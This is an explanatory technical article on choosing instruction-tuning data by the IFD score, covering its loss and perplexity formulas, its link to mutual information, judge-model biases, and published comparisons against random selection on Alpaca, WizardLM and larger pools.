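# Choosing instruction-tuning data by the difficulty gap between small and large models

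## What is instruction tuning, and why select its examples?

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on examples that pair an instruction with a response, so that the model learns to follow instructions. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and it may well follow a question with more questions, since the web is full of lists of them. After instruction tuning, the model answers the question instead. Public collections hold tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, many of them written by other language models and a fair number of them wrong or trivial. Data selection means training on only part of such a collection. Some selection methods rank the examples by how hard they are for the model being trained, and one of these compares the difficulty for a small model with the difficulty for a large one.

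### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining repeats this prediction over an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really came next get a higher probability. (A "7B" model has seven billion parameters.)

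Suppose the instruction is "Suggest a quick breakfast", the response is "Try boiled eggs", and each word is one token. The model gives "Try" a probability of 0.25, then "boiled" 0.125, then "eggs" 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69. Their average, 1.39, is the loss. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here exactly 4: on average the model was as unsure as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens. A model certain of every token would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. For a response A of N tokens to an instruction Q, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, write the loss as

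L(A | Q) = −(1/N) · Σ log P(aᵢ | Q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response.

Because the loss is an average over tokens, a single surprising token can dominate a short response. If "boiled" had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity of the three-word answer would rise from 4 to 20. In a thirty-token response that also started at 4, the same surprise would raise it only to about 4.7. Anyone using perplexity to measure difficulty therefore needs to consider response length.

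The usual form of instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning, minimises this same loss, with the instruction as context and the response as the text to predict. The loss doesn't measure whether the response is true or useful, so training on a wrong answer makes it more probable, just as training on a right one does. The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of examples.

### Alpaca and Evol-Instruct

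Two datasets recur throughout the work on selection. The older is *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023). They started from 175 human-written pairs and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce similar ones, which gave them about 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7B version of Meta's LLaMA model on these examples in three hours. Five of them compared its answers blind with those of text-davinci-003, and the small model won 90 comparisons to 89. Its answers were short, like those of text-davinci-003, and it seemed to make things up even more often.

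*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a procedure in which a language model rewrites instructions to make them more complex. The WizardLM team took Alpaca's instructions and put them through four rounds of rewriting by ChatGPT. In each round every instruction met one of six prompts, chosen at random. Five of the prompts deepen it:

- add a constraint;
- deepen the question;
- make it more concrete;
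- require more reasoning steps;
- complicate the input, for instance with a table or code.

The sixth is for creating a new, rarer instruction in the same domain. The prompt for adding constraints allows only 10 to 20 extra words, because the team expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to harm the trained model. ChatGPT also wrote the responses. The team discarded a rewritten instruction when it added nothing to the original, or when ChatGPT's reply was short and contained the word "sorry". This last rule limits the dataset's difficulty to roughly what ChatGPT could handle in early 2023.

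Four rounds produced 250,000 examples, from which the team drew 70,000 for training. Later papers call this sample WizardLM 70K. It differs from Alpaca in both the complexity of its instructions and the teacher that wrote the responses, so comparisons between the two need some care. To control for the teacher in its own comparison, the WizardLM team replaced Alpaca's responses with new ones from ChatGPT. Papers that use the two datasets as published lack this control.

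### Judge models

Open-ended instructions have many good answers, so they are hard to score automatically. The common solution is to have a strong language model, called a judge, grade or compare the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, math and coding. A model's MT-Bench score is usually the average of GPT-4's grades on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports a win rate. The baseline changed from text-davinci-003 to the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so earlier and later win rates are not comparable.

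Zheng's team also documented errors in the models' judgments. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded an answer with a reworded copy of its own list, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 9%. On ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Giving it a reference solution cut this to 3.

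For data selection, the preference for length is the most troublesome of these biases. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed instead of concise answers. They correct for this with a regression that estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. The correction narrows the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but some effect of length remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports corrected win rates for a single model ranging from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

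Newer judges have different biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five more recent models and found that the order of the answers had almost no effect. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones. The largest bias was toward formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, far more than human readers did. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that judges that also handle images are still sensitive to order, length and whether the judge wrote the answer itself.

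A selection rule that happens to favor long responses tends to produce a model that writes long answers. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a win rate that isn't corrected for length will overstate the rule's benefit. The early selection studies all relied on 2023-generation judges for at least part of their evidence.

### How selection became a subject

The idea that a small training set might be enough owes much to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned the 65B LLaMA on 1,000 examples, 750 from online forums and how-to sites and 250 written or picked by hand. Human raters tended to prefer its answers to those of the same model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. To explain this, Zhou's team proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and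 format to use with people, which takes few examples.

Follow-up experiments on a 7B model tested the effects of quality, variety and quantity. With 2,000 training examples each, the model trained on filtered answers from the forum Stack Exchange scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than the one trained on unfiltered answers. It also outscored the one trained on well-written wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to sixteenfold brought no improvement. ChatGPT did the grading, and the wikiHow comparison mixes variety with the sites' other differences, as Zhou's team acknowledged. As training went on, the model's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the quality of its own answers rose too. The team therefore chose the best version of the model by hand.

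Curating by hand is slow, and the next step was to have a model do it. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 that scored at least 4.5. On four test sets, GPT-4 judged models trained on this subset to be better than models trained on the full set. Three human raters broadly agreed, giving the 13B model trained on the subset 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. A random subset of the same size did worse, so the gain did not come from the smaller size alone. However, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 7B model scored 38.8% when trained on the subset, compared with 40.9% when trained on all the data.

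AlpaGasus removes bad responses but does not measure which of the good ones are most useful for training. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) assessed the instructions instead. They had ChatGPT tag each instruction with the intentions in it, such as "information retrieval", and merged the results into about 6,600 distinct tags. They defined a dataset's complexity as the average number of tags per instruction, and its diversity as the share of all tags that appear in it at least once. By this measure, the evolved version of Alpaca is more complex than the original. From a pool of 306,000 examples, Lu's team selected 6,000 that had many tags each and together covered every tag. A 13B LLaMA trained on them scored 6.44 on MT-Bench. Vicuna, the best rival built on the same model, was trained on 125,000 examples and scored 6.39. The difference is about the size of the variation between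 repeated GPT-4 gradings (a standard deviation of 0.04), so it is safer to treat the two models as tied, with Lu's team using about a twentieth as much data.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, combined complexity, quality and diversity in a selection method called DEITA. They noticed that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time, so they had it rewrite each of 2,000 instructions five times, adding complexity each time, and rank the six versions together. They trained a small model on these rankings to predict complexity, and a second one in the same way to predict quality, using progressively improved responses. DEITA ranks examples by the product of the two scores and selects from the top, skipping any that resemble ones already chosen. A 13B LLaMA trained on 6,000 examples selected this way scored 6.46 on MT-Bench,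 compared with 5.84 when trained on 6,000 random examples from the same pool.

The same paper also tests earlier selection methods. An AlpaGasus-style selection scored 5.61, below random. ChatGPT's accuracy ratings also lost to random selection, 4.44 to 4.93, in a poorer pool drawn largely from Alpaca, so the first result can't be explained only by a good pool that left little to filter out. LIMA's 1,000 examples scored 4.29, though the comparison isn't fair because that set is one-sixth the size. Perplexity, the plainest measure of difficulty, did worst. The 6,000 examples with the highest perplexity scored 4.06 in the good pool and 1.89 in the poor one. Liu and colleagues found that these examples mostly had very short responses, as the breakfast arithmetic would suggest.

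### Quality, difficulty, complexity and diversity

These studies use four words for what makes an example worth keeping, and they are worth distinguishing because the literature often mixes them. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) note in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* that difficulty is "sometimes referred to as *complexity*", and Liu's team lists perplexity among its measures of complexity.

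The quality of a response depends on whether it is correct, is helpful and does what the instruction asked. The complexity of an instruction is the number of requirements or steps it contains, which one can count without running the model that will be trained. Diversity is a property of the whole set rather than of individual examples.

Difficulty is how badly a model does on an example, and more complex examples aren't always more difficult. "Multiply 48,213,977 by 90,166,358" is a single short request, but a small model will probably fail at it. "Write a cheerful four-line birthday poem for my aunt, mention tea and sign it from Sam" has half a dozen requirements, yet almost any model should manage it. Measures of complexity can also be biased. Mirza and colleagues show that DEITA's complexity scorer strongly favors long texts. Difficulty is also easy to confuse with poor quality, since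 a model may give a response a low probability simply because the response is wrong.

An example's difficulty depends on the model, but several methods give each example a single rating for all models. Mirza's team ran 18 models on 20,000 examples and trained a scorer to predict how likely an average model is to fail. *CROWDSELECT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 models' answers to each instruction, has other models grade them, and defines difficulty as the negative of the mean grade. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score from *From Quantity to Quality* instead uses one particular model and measures how little an instruction helps that model predict the response.

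If nine of the 19 models answer an instruction well and ten answer it badly, its mean grade is about the same as that of an instruction all 19 answer only partly well. CROWDSELECT also records the spread of the grades, which distinguishes the two cases, but the spread is still a single number for all the models. Someone about to train one of the ten weaker models still needs to know whether the instruction is hard for that model.

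## How is the instruction-following difficulty score computed?

The IFD score compares two losses that one model computes on the same response, one with the instruction as context and one without it. Both times, the model only assigns probabilities to the tokens of a response already in the dataset and generates no text. The score is higher when the instruction does less to help the model predict the response.

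Li and colleagues, who introduced the score in 2023, use the loss L(A | Q) for the pass with the instruction. This is the conditioned loss. The direct loss leaves the instruction out:

L(A) = −(1/N) · Σ log P(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The IFD score is the ratio of the two:

IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

In the breakfast example, "Try boiled eggs" had a conditioned loss of 1.39. Suppose that without the instruction the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.4. The direct loss is then 3.14, and the score is 1.39 / 3.14 = 0.44.

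Li's team divides the conditioned loss by the direct loss to reduce the influence of the response itself, though they say this removes only part of it. A high conditioned loss can mean that the model can't follow the instruction, but also that the response contains text that is hard to predict in any context, such as a surname or a line of verse. The team thought mixing the two was acceptable for older models, which had to learn both the knowledge and the task during fine-tuning. Current models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, so the team wanted a measure of what the instruction contributes.

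### Two formulas with one name

A few months later, much the same team changed the formula. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, define the IFD score as a ratio of perplexities. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, this amounts to subtracting one loss from the other:

IFD(Q, A) = PPL(A | Q) / PPL(A) = exp(L(A | Q) − L(A))

The score is described as one that "compares the losses or perplexities", but these two versions can rank examples in opposite orders, even though both approach 1 when the instruction hardly helps. Suppose one example has a conditioned loss of 1.2 and a direct loss of 2.0, and another has a conditioned loss of 0.3 and a direct loss of 0.6. The loss ratios are 0.60 and 0.50, so the first example counts as harder. The perplexity ratios are exp(−0.8) = 0.45 and exp(−0.3) = 0.74, so the second counts as harder.

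This is because the loss ratio depends on the share of the loss that the instruction removes (40% and 50% here), while the perplexity ratio depends on the amount removed (0.8 and 0.3 per token). If the model can already predict a response without the instruction, there is little loss to remove, so the perplexity ratio must be high. The conditioned loss can't be negative, so the perplexity ratio can't fall below exp(−L(A)). With a direct loss of 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.90, even if the instruction contains the entire response.

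This can happen with real data. Li and colleagues print both losses for five Alpaca examples, which they chose to illustrate the loss ratio. The perplexity ratios follow from the same numbers:

| Example | Direct loss | Conditioned loss | Loss ratio | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the coronavirus briefly | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Write a poem about a struggle against an unseen force | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
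| Summarize a conversation about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Name the emotion in a tweet | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Give a famous quote from *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

(The paper gives the poem a score of 0.928, which doesn't match its two losses.) The *Pride and Prejudice* quote has the lowest loss ratio of the five, and the team presents it as an example not worth training on, because the model clearly saw the book in training and reproduces the line almost perfectly when asked. The perplexity ratio ranks the same quote second hardest of the five, ahead of the poem, which the team presents as worth learning. These five hand-picked examples show that such reversals can be large, but not how often they occur in a whole dataset.

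Many later papers use the perplexity ratio, including *CodeACT* (2024), which selects training data for programming models. But *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses the loss ratio to select examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Two papers that report selecting "by IFD" may therefore have selected quite different examples.

### The link with mutual information

The perplexity ratio has a simple interpretation in information theory. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between an instruction and a response is

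PMI(Q; A) = log [P(A | Q) / P(A)]

It is positive when the instruction makes the response more probable, zero when the instruction makes no difference, and negative when the instruction makes the response less probable. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so log P(A | Q) = −N · L(A | Q) and log P(A) = −N · L(A). Substituting these gives

PMI(Q; A) = N · (L(A) − L(A | Q))

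The bracket is the exponent of the perplexity ratio with its sign reversed. Therefore

log [PPL(A | Q) / PPL(A)] = −PMI(Q; A) / N

In words, the log of the perplexity ratio is minus the mutual information per token. For the loss ratio, the same substitution gives

L(A | Q) / L(A) = 1 − PMI(Q; A) / (−log P(A))

where −log P(A) is the total loss of the response without the instruction. Li and colleagues mention PMI as a related idea but don't derive either relation.

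Dividing by N can bring the perplexity ratio closer to 1 for longer responses. Suppose an instruction supplies 10 units of information about a response, measured in natural logarithms. The ratio is exp(−1) = 0.37 if the response has 10 tokens and exp(−0.05) = 0.95 if it has 200. Longer responses often contain more information about the instruction, but the amount need not grow in proportion to their length, because the early part of a long response already shows what the rest is about. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) illustrates this with a response that mentions a famous scientist and then the name "Albert". The model gives "Einstein" a high probability as the next word whether the instruction was to name a famous scientist or to say who proposed the theory of relativity.

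Fu's team measured how common such tokens are. They express the perplexity ratio in terms of the average change that the instruction makes to the log-probability of each response token. In Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, the change was at most 0.01 for about 22% of response tokens with GPT-2 as the scorer, and for about 28% with the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. If the instruction raised every token's log-probability by only 0.01, the response would score 0.99. That is close to the best possible score under a rule that prefers high ones, even though the instruction would have almost nothing to do with the response.

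Short responses have the opposite problem. The full response to the tweet question in the table is the single word "Frustration". The word is very hard to predict with nothing before it but easy to predict with the instruction, so the score is tiny. Li's team consider the low scores of very short responses a good feature of the method. The low scores keep the method from selecting thousands of one-word answers, as selection by plain perplexity tends to do. They also bias the selection toward long responses, which judge models tend to rate higher.

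### The threshold of 1

Li and colleagues discard examples that score above 1. Both versions of the score exceed 1 exactly when the conditioned loss is larger than the direct loss, which means the mutual information is negative. So for a given model, this cutoff removes the same examples under both formulas, though the formulas rank the remaining ones differently.

Extra context should normally make a text easier to predict, so a score above 1 suggests that the response doesn't belong with its instruction. If a dataset paired "Suggest a quick breakfast" with a paragraph on tax law, for example, the instruction would make words about food more likely and the actual response less likely. *Quality over Quantity* discards examples that score 1 or higher, and notes that this threshold, unlike most, needs no tuning.

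The method keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1 and discards those above 1 as broken. An irrelevant instruction may raise or lower the probability of a response only slightly, so some mismatched pairs would score just over 1 and be discarded, while others would score just under 1 and rank among the best examples. Trivial changes in wording can also change a score a lot. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean" in an instruction asking for the average of four integers, the score dropped sharply. Their method counts only the tokens that the instruction affects most. It also adds small random noise to the model's internal representation of the text several times and favors examples whose scores stay high and steady.

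Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same quantity. They subtract the conditioned loss from the direct loss, summed over the tokens, which gives the mutual information. They treat a high value as a sign that an example is well matched and easy to learn, discard the examples with the lowest values, and train on the rest from high to low. They therefore start with examples at the low end of the IFD ranking, which Li's team leaves out. Their data explain much of the disagreement. In most of their tests, they had deliberately damaged half of the examples. They also analyzed 8,000 medical examples, half of them damaged by methods such as truncation and swapped responses, and found that low mutual information was concentrated among the examples the model had trouble learning. A high IFD score may well indicate a demanding instruction in a clean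 dataset, but in a dirty one it is often a sign of a faulty example.

Other papers also differ on what the score means. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) takes a high score as evidence that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful. *Towards Automatic Continual Learning* (2025) wrongly associates low scores with generic responses that hardly depend on the instruction. A low score means that the instruction changed the prediction a great deal. The paper also lists scores below 0 as anomalies, though neither formula can produce them.

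### The original procedure

The method in *From Quantity to Quality* had five steps:

1. Convert each instruction into a vector by averaging the base model's final-layer states over its tokens. Group the vectors into 100 clusters and draw 10 examples from each.
2. Train the base model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch, meaning a single pass through them.
3. With this briefly trained model, compute both losses for every example in the dataset.
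4. Discard scores above 1 and keep the highest of the rest, up to the selection budget. The team tried budgets between 5% and 20% of the dataset.
5. Train the base model on the examples kept, this time for three epochs.

The brief training is meant to make the conditioned loss meaningful. The loss of a model that has only been pretrained depends partly on whether it predicts that an answer will follow the instruction at all. After a little instruction tuning it does predict one, so the loss depends more on the particular instruction. The team took the figure of 1,000 examples from LIMA.

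Li and colleagues tested how much brief training the scoring model needs by selecting Alpaca examples with differently trained versions of it and having ChatGPT judge the results. A model with no brief training gave the weakest selections, although training on its top 10% still beat training on all of Alpaca. Brief training on 100 examples helped slightly, and 300 helped clearly, but 500 gave no further improvement. The choice of examples for brief training mattered little. Whether the team picked 1,000 of them at random, from clusters or by difficulty, the final models beat the one trained on the full dataset.

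More training was not better, however. When the team scored the dataset with a fully trained Alpaca model, the selected examples did only about as well as the whole dataset. The team attributes this to the fully trained model having moved too far from the base model to measure which examples are hard for the base model. It had also already trained on every response it was scoring, which probably made its losses less informative.

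Brief training requires a separate training run for every new combination of model and dataset before scoring, which Li's team call the main limitation of their method. With the newer LLaMA2 models, they skipped it and scored examples with the base model directly, after placing each one in the prompt format of the Vicuna chatbot, which presents the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Given a user's question in this format, a pretrained model is already likely to produce an answer next, so the format achieves much of what brief training does. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues dropped the step entirely and scored the data with GPT-2, a far smaller model than the one they then trained. The 2023 paper still recommends brief training for research, on the grounds that it gives better results, and scoring with the base model for practical use.

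### What scores high and what scores low

Li and colleagues ran a parser over the instructions in the top and bottom 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples each, and counted the main verbs and their objects to see what the score selects. The most common pairs in the top group were "write story" (119 times), "generate story" (98), "generate list" (66) and "explain concept" (48). Together, "write story", "generate story" and "create story" make up a tenth of the group. The most common pairs in the bottom group were "rewrite sentence" (155), "edit sentence" (89), "change sentence" (37) and "classify sentence" (36).

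The pattern doesn't depend on the brief training or on the loss ratio. *Superfiltering* repeated the count with the perplexity ratio and two models without instruction tuning, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. Stories again came out at the top and rewritten sentences at the bottom. When the instructions are mapped by similarity, the high and low scorers from the 2023 study fall in clearly separate regions, so the score seems to sort examples largely by type of task.

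Li's team explain the pattern by saying that high-scoring instructions demand creativity and deep understanding, while low-scoring ones are more about following rules. They had ChatGPT rate 100 instructions from each extreme, and the high scorers got higher ratings for scope, complexity, depth and knowledge required, and lower ones for clarity and especially simplicity. This partly supports their interpretation, but ChatGPT rated how demanding the instructions looked, not how badly the model being trained would do on them.

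### Difficulty or open-endedness?

There is a more mundane explanation for the stories' scores. "Write a story" has countless good responses, and the dataset contains one of them. No model could predict which one, however well it writes, so the instruction removes little of the loss. By contrast, the input for "Rewrite this sentence" already contains most of the words in the response. In the car maintenance example from the table, the response repeats much of the input nearly word for word, so a model can predict it largely by copying.

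An example can also score high because the model predicts the response well with or without the instruction, as the coronavirus example does. Li's team take its score of 0.91 as evidence that the model is poor at following the instruction. But its conditioned loss of 0.696 is a perplexity of 2.0, so the model predicts the response very well. Without the instruction, the perplexity is only 2.1, most likely because the response opens with "Coronavirus is a type of virus" and so reveals its subject. On these numbers, the model has little left to learn from the example, yet the example ranks near the top under both formulas.

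Treating low mutual information as a sign of difficulty is better justified in classification, where each input has one correct label. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much information a given family of models can extract from an input about its label, and treats inputs that yield less as harder. If a model can extract little information from a review about whether its label is "positive" or "negative", it will probably get the label wrong. But an instruction can have many good responses, so a model that can't predict Alpaca's particular poem may still write a good one.

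The score can even fall as an instruction gets more demanding. In the earlier request for a birthday poem that mentions tea and is signed by Sam, each requirement reveals some of the words in the response, so adding requirements may lower the score even though the model has more conditions to satisfy. *CodeACT* acknowledges that a low score can come from a detailed instruction as well as from a simple task.

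A high score is also weak evidence that an example would teach the model much. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) placed each example in the prompt ahead of related ones and measured how far it lowered their IFD scores. They then compared the examples that helped most with those that had the highest IFD scores. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 10% of their members on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14% on WizardLM, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The rank correlations over the full datasets were positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although they describe the relationship as negative in the abstract. The comparison is only indirect evidence about training, because an example that helps as a demonstration in a prompt may not help as training data.

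The score can still detect difficulty. If each digit of the answer to the earlier example, "Multiply 48,213,977 by 90,166,358", is a token, then without the instruction every digit is close to a one-in-ten guess, with a loss of about 2.3. A model that can't multiply gains little from the instruction, so the example scores near 1. For a model that multiplies reliably, the loss ratio is near 0 and the perplexity ratio is about 0.1. A small model might give this multiplication and a request for a story the same score of 0.9, whereas a stronger model would score the multiplication far lower and the story still high.

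## Does training on high-scoring examples work?

Li and colleagues first tested the score on LLaMA-7B. They trained it on the 5% of Alpaca examples with the highest IFD scores, about 2,600, and compared it with the official Alpaca model, which was trained on all 52,000. Both models answered about 1,000 instructions from five test sets. GPT-4 graded each pair of answers in both orders and preferred the model trained on 5% of the data. Three people also compared the answers to 100 of the instructions, and the majority decided each comparison. The model trained on 5% of the data won 49, tied 25 and lost 26. A second model, trained on the top 10% of WizardLM, won 37, tied 32 and lost 31 against one trained on the whole set, a difference too small to show which model is better.

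The high-IFD model's win over the model trained on the full dataset shows that a small part of the data can be enough, but any other small part might have done as well. Li's team therefore trained models on four other subsets of Alpaca, each also 5% of the data. The second column of the table shows how human raters judged the high-IFD model against each of the others, and the last two columns give scores on multiple-choice tests.

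| Training data | High-IFD model's wins, ties and losses | Average of four tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest IFD | | 52.1 | 36.5 |
| Random | 58, 23, 19 | 50.6 | 32.9 |
| Spread over clusters of similar instructions | 61, 21, 18 | 49.5 | 29.2 |
| Highest conditioned loss | 76, 15, 9 | 47.5 | 35.4 |
| Lowest IFD | 87, 8, 5 | 50.8 | 34.8 |
| All of Alpaca | 49, 25, 26 | 50.2 | 41.7 |

The raters preferred the high-IFD model to every rival, most strongly to the one trained on the lowest-scoring examples. The models' scores differed much less on the multiple-choice tests, where the lowest-IFD model did slightly better than both the model trained on random examples and the one trained on the full dataset. These tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the printed options, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Many low-scoring Alpaca examples have a single word or a corrected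 sentence as the response, so a model trained on them probably writes very short answers. People mark such answers down, but multiple-choice tests don't measure answer length.

MMLU fell from 41.7 to 36.5, a result that gets less attention than the wins. The four-test average still rose because the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, went up from 42.7 to 53.9. But the model trained on the random subset scored 53.5 on ARC, so almost none of that gain came from selecting by IFD. Selecting by IFD didn't cause the drop in MMLU either, since the model trained on the random subset fell further, to 32.9. Training on so little of Alpaca seems to lower this model's MMLU score however one chooses the examples, and choosing by IFD lowered it the least. With the newer LLaMA2-7B, the top 5% lowered MMLU from 47.0 to 44.2 and the top 10% only to 46.6. With LLaMA2-13B, the top 5% raised it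 from 54.1 to 55.7. Li's team published no random comparison for the LLaMA2 models.

Math and coding were the weak areas, even with GPT-4 as the judge. On one test set, the model trained on the WizardLM selection won none of the math or coding comparisons with the full-data model and lost about two thirds of them. But these comparisons covered only about ten questions, and on another test set the same model won more math questions than it lost. The team suspects that a 7B model starts out so weak at these tasks that it needs more examples than a small selection contains.

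### Against random choice

Choosing examples at random requires no scoring, so a selection method is worth using only if it does better. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested several methods against random selection, including the original IFD procedure. They trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four datasets and compared the resulting models by AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate. Only DEITA, the method that combines complexity, quality and diversity, beat random selection throughout. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, IFD selection was the best of all the methods at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. Any two selections of 10,000 from Dolly must share at least 5,000 examples, so much of this reversal may be noise, and if so, the win at 5,000 may be noise too.

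However, one of their controls supports selection. They drew a second kind of random subset only from examples that none of the methods had chosen, and it did worse than everything else in most tests. Between them, the methods therefore seem to find some examples worth having. An ordinary random subset also includes some of these, which may be why it is so hard to beat.

Which method looks best also depends on the test. Diddee and Ippolito compared win rates on AlpacaEval with accuracy on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Both tests are meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, but their results were weakly correlated at the smallest budget and almost negatively correlated at larger ones.

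Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used much larger pools and only tests with checkable answers. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, which has more than 440,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. From each pool they selected 10,000 examples by IFD and by several other methods, and made five random draws. The scores below are averages over reasoning, grade-school math, programming, MMLU and IFEval.

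| Pool and target model | Highest IFD | Five random draws | Long examples from each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 55.1 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 58.2 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 48.7 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 57.4 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 58.6 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 53.1 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 55.5 |

In three of the four settings, the IFD selection did worse than the worst of the five random draws, and in the fourth it fell within their range. The five draws also show that chance alone can move the average by between 1 and 2.5 points, and many published gains from data selection are smaller than that.

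The individual scores are erratic. With Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes, the IFD selection gave the best programming score, 68.5, but an MMLU score of only 56.7, compared with about 68 for every random draw. With Llama3-8B on the same pool, it gave the worst programming score, 32.4, which is below the model's score before instruction tuning. A selection rule that reliably found instructive examples should give more consistent results.

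### Larger pools, worse selections

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the source datasets of Tülu 2, an openly documented instruction-tuned model, without the trimming its makers had done. This gave them 5.8 million examples of mixed quality. They trained Llama 2 7B on various selections from these examples and tested each resulting model on AlpacaEval and six tasks with checkable answers.

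Their preferred method, RDS+, selects examples by their similarity to a few sample questions from the target tasks, not by difficulty. It represents each example and question as a vector, an average of a model's final-layer states with more weight on later tokens, and picks the examples closest to the questions. "Balanced random" in the table means a random draw that takes as equally as possible from each source. The averages over the six tasks are calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

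| Selection budget and pool | Test | Highest IFD | Balanced random | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 200,000 | AlpacaEval | 45.9 | 33.2 | 42.3 |
| | Six checkable tasks | 37.5 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
| 10,000 of 5.8 million | AlpacaEval | 44.6 | 29.0 | 53.5 |
| | Six checkable tasks | 34.3 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| 326,000 of 5.8 million | AlpacaEval | 57.4 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| | Six checkable tasks | 32.2 | 48.2 | 51.8 |

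On AlpacaEval, where a judge model grades the answers, selecting by IFD scores 12 to 16 points higher than random selection. With 326,000 examples, it even outperforms Tülu 2's hand-built mixture, which scored 54.4. On the checkable tasks, it scores lower than random selection every time, by 6 to 16 points. Averaging all seven tests hides this split, and a study that used only one kind of test would have concluded that IFD was either clearly better or clearly worse than random selection.

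Much of the loss comes from SQuAD, a task with questions about Wikipedia passages, where answers are scored by the words they share with a short reference answer. The model trained on 326,000 high-IFD examples scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for the balanced random one. It could probably still understand the passages. In pilot runs, Ivison's team noticed that models often gave the right answer in a long sentence, which this scoring penalizes. The team put worked examples in the prompt to prevent this, but a model trained on thousands of chatty responses may not have followed them. Even without SQuAD, the IFD selection averages 35.2 on the remaining five tasks, compared with 40.3 for the random one.

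The comparison with RDS+ is less fair than the one with random selection, because RDS+ uses sample questions from each test and the IFD score does not. To see how much this matters, Ivison's team replaced those samples with questions from Arena Hard, a collection of demanding user requests. The average for RDS+ across the seven tests barely changed, falling from 50.9 to 50.4. But when they repeated this with Llama 3.1 and the data behind Tülu 3, the Arena Hard version scored 67.3, well below the 74.7 for random selection. How well selection by similarity works therefore depends on the sample questions.

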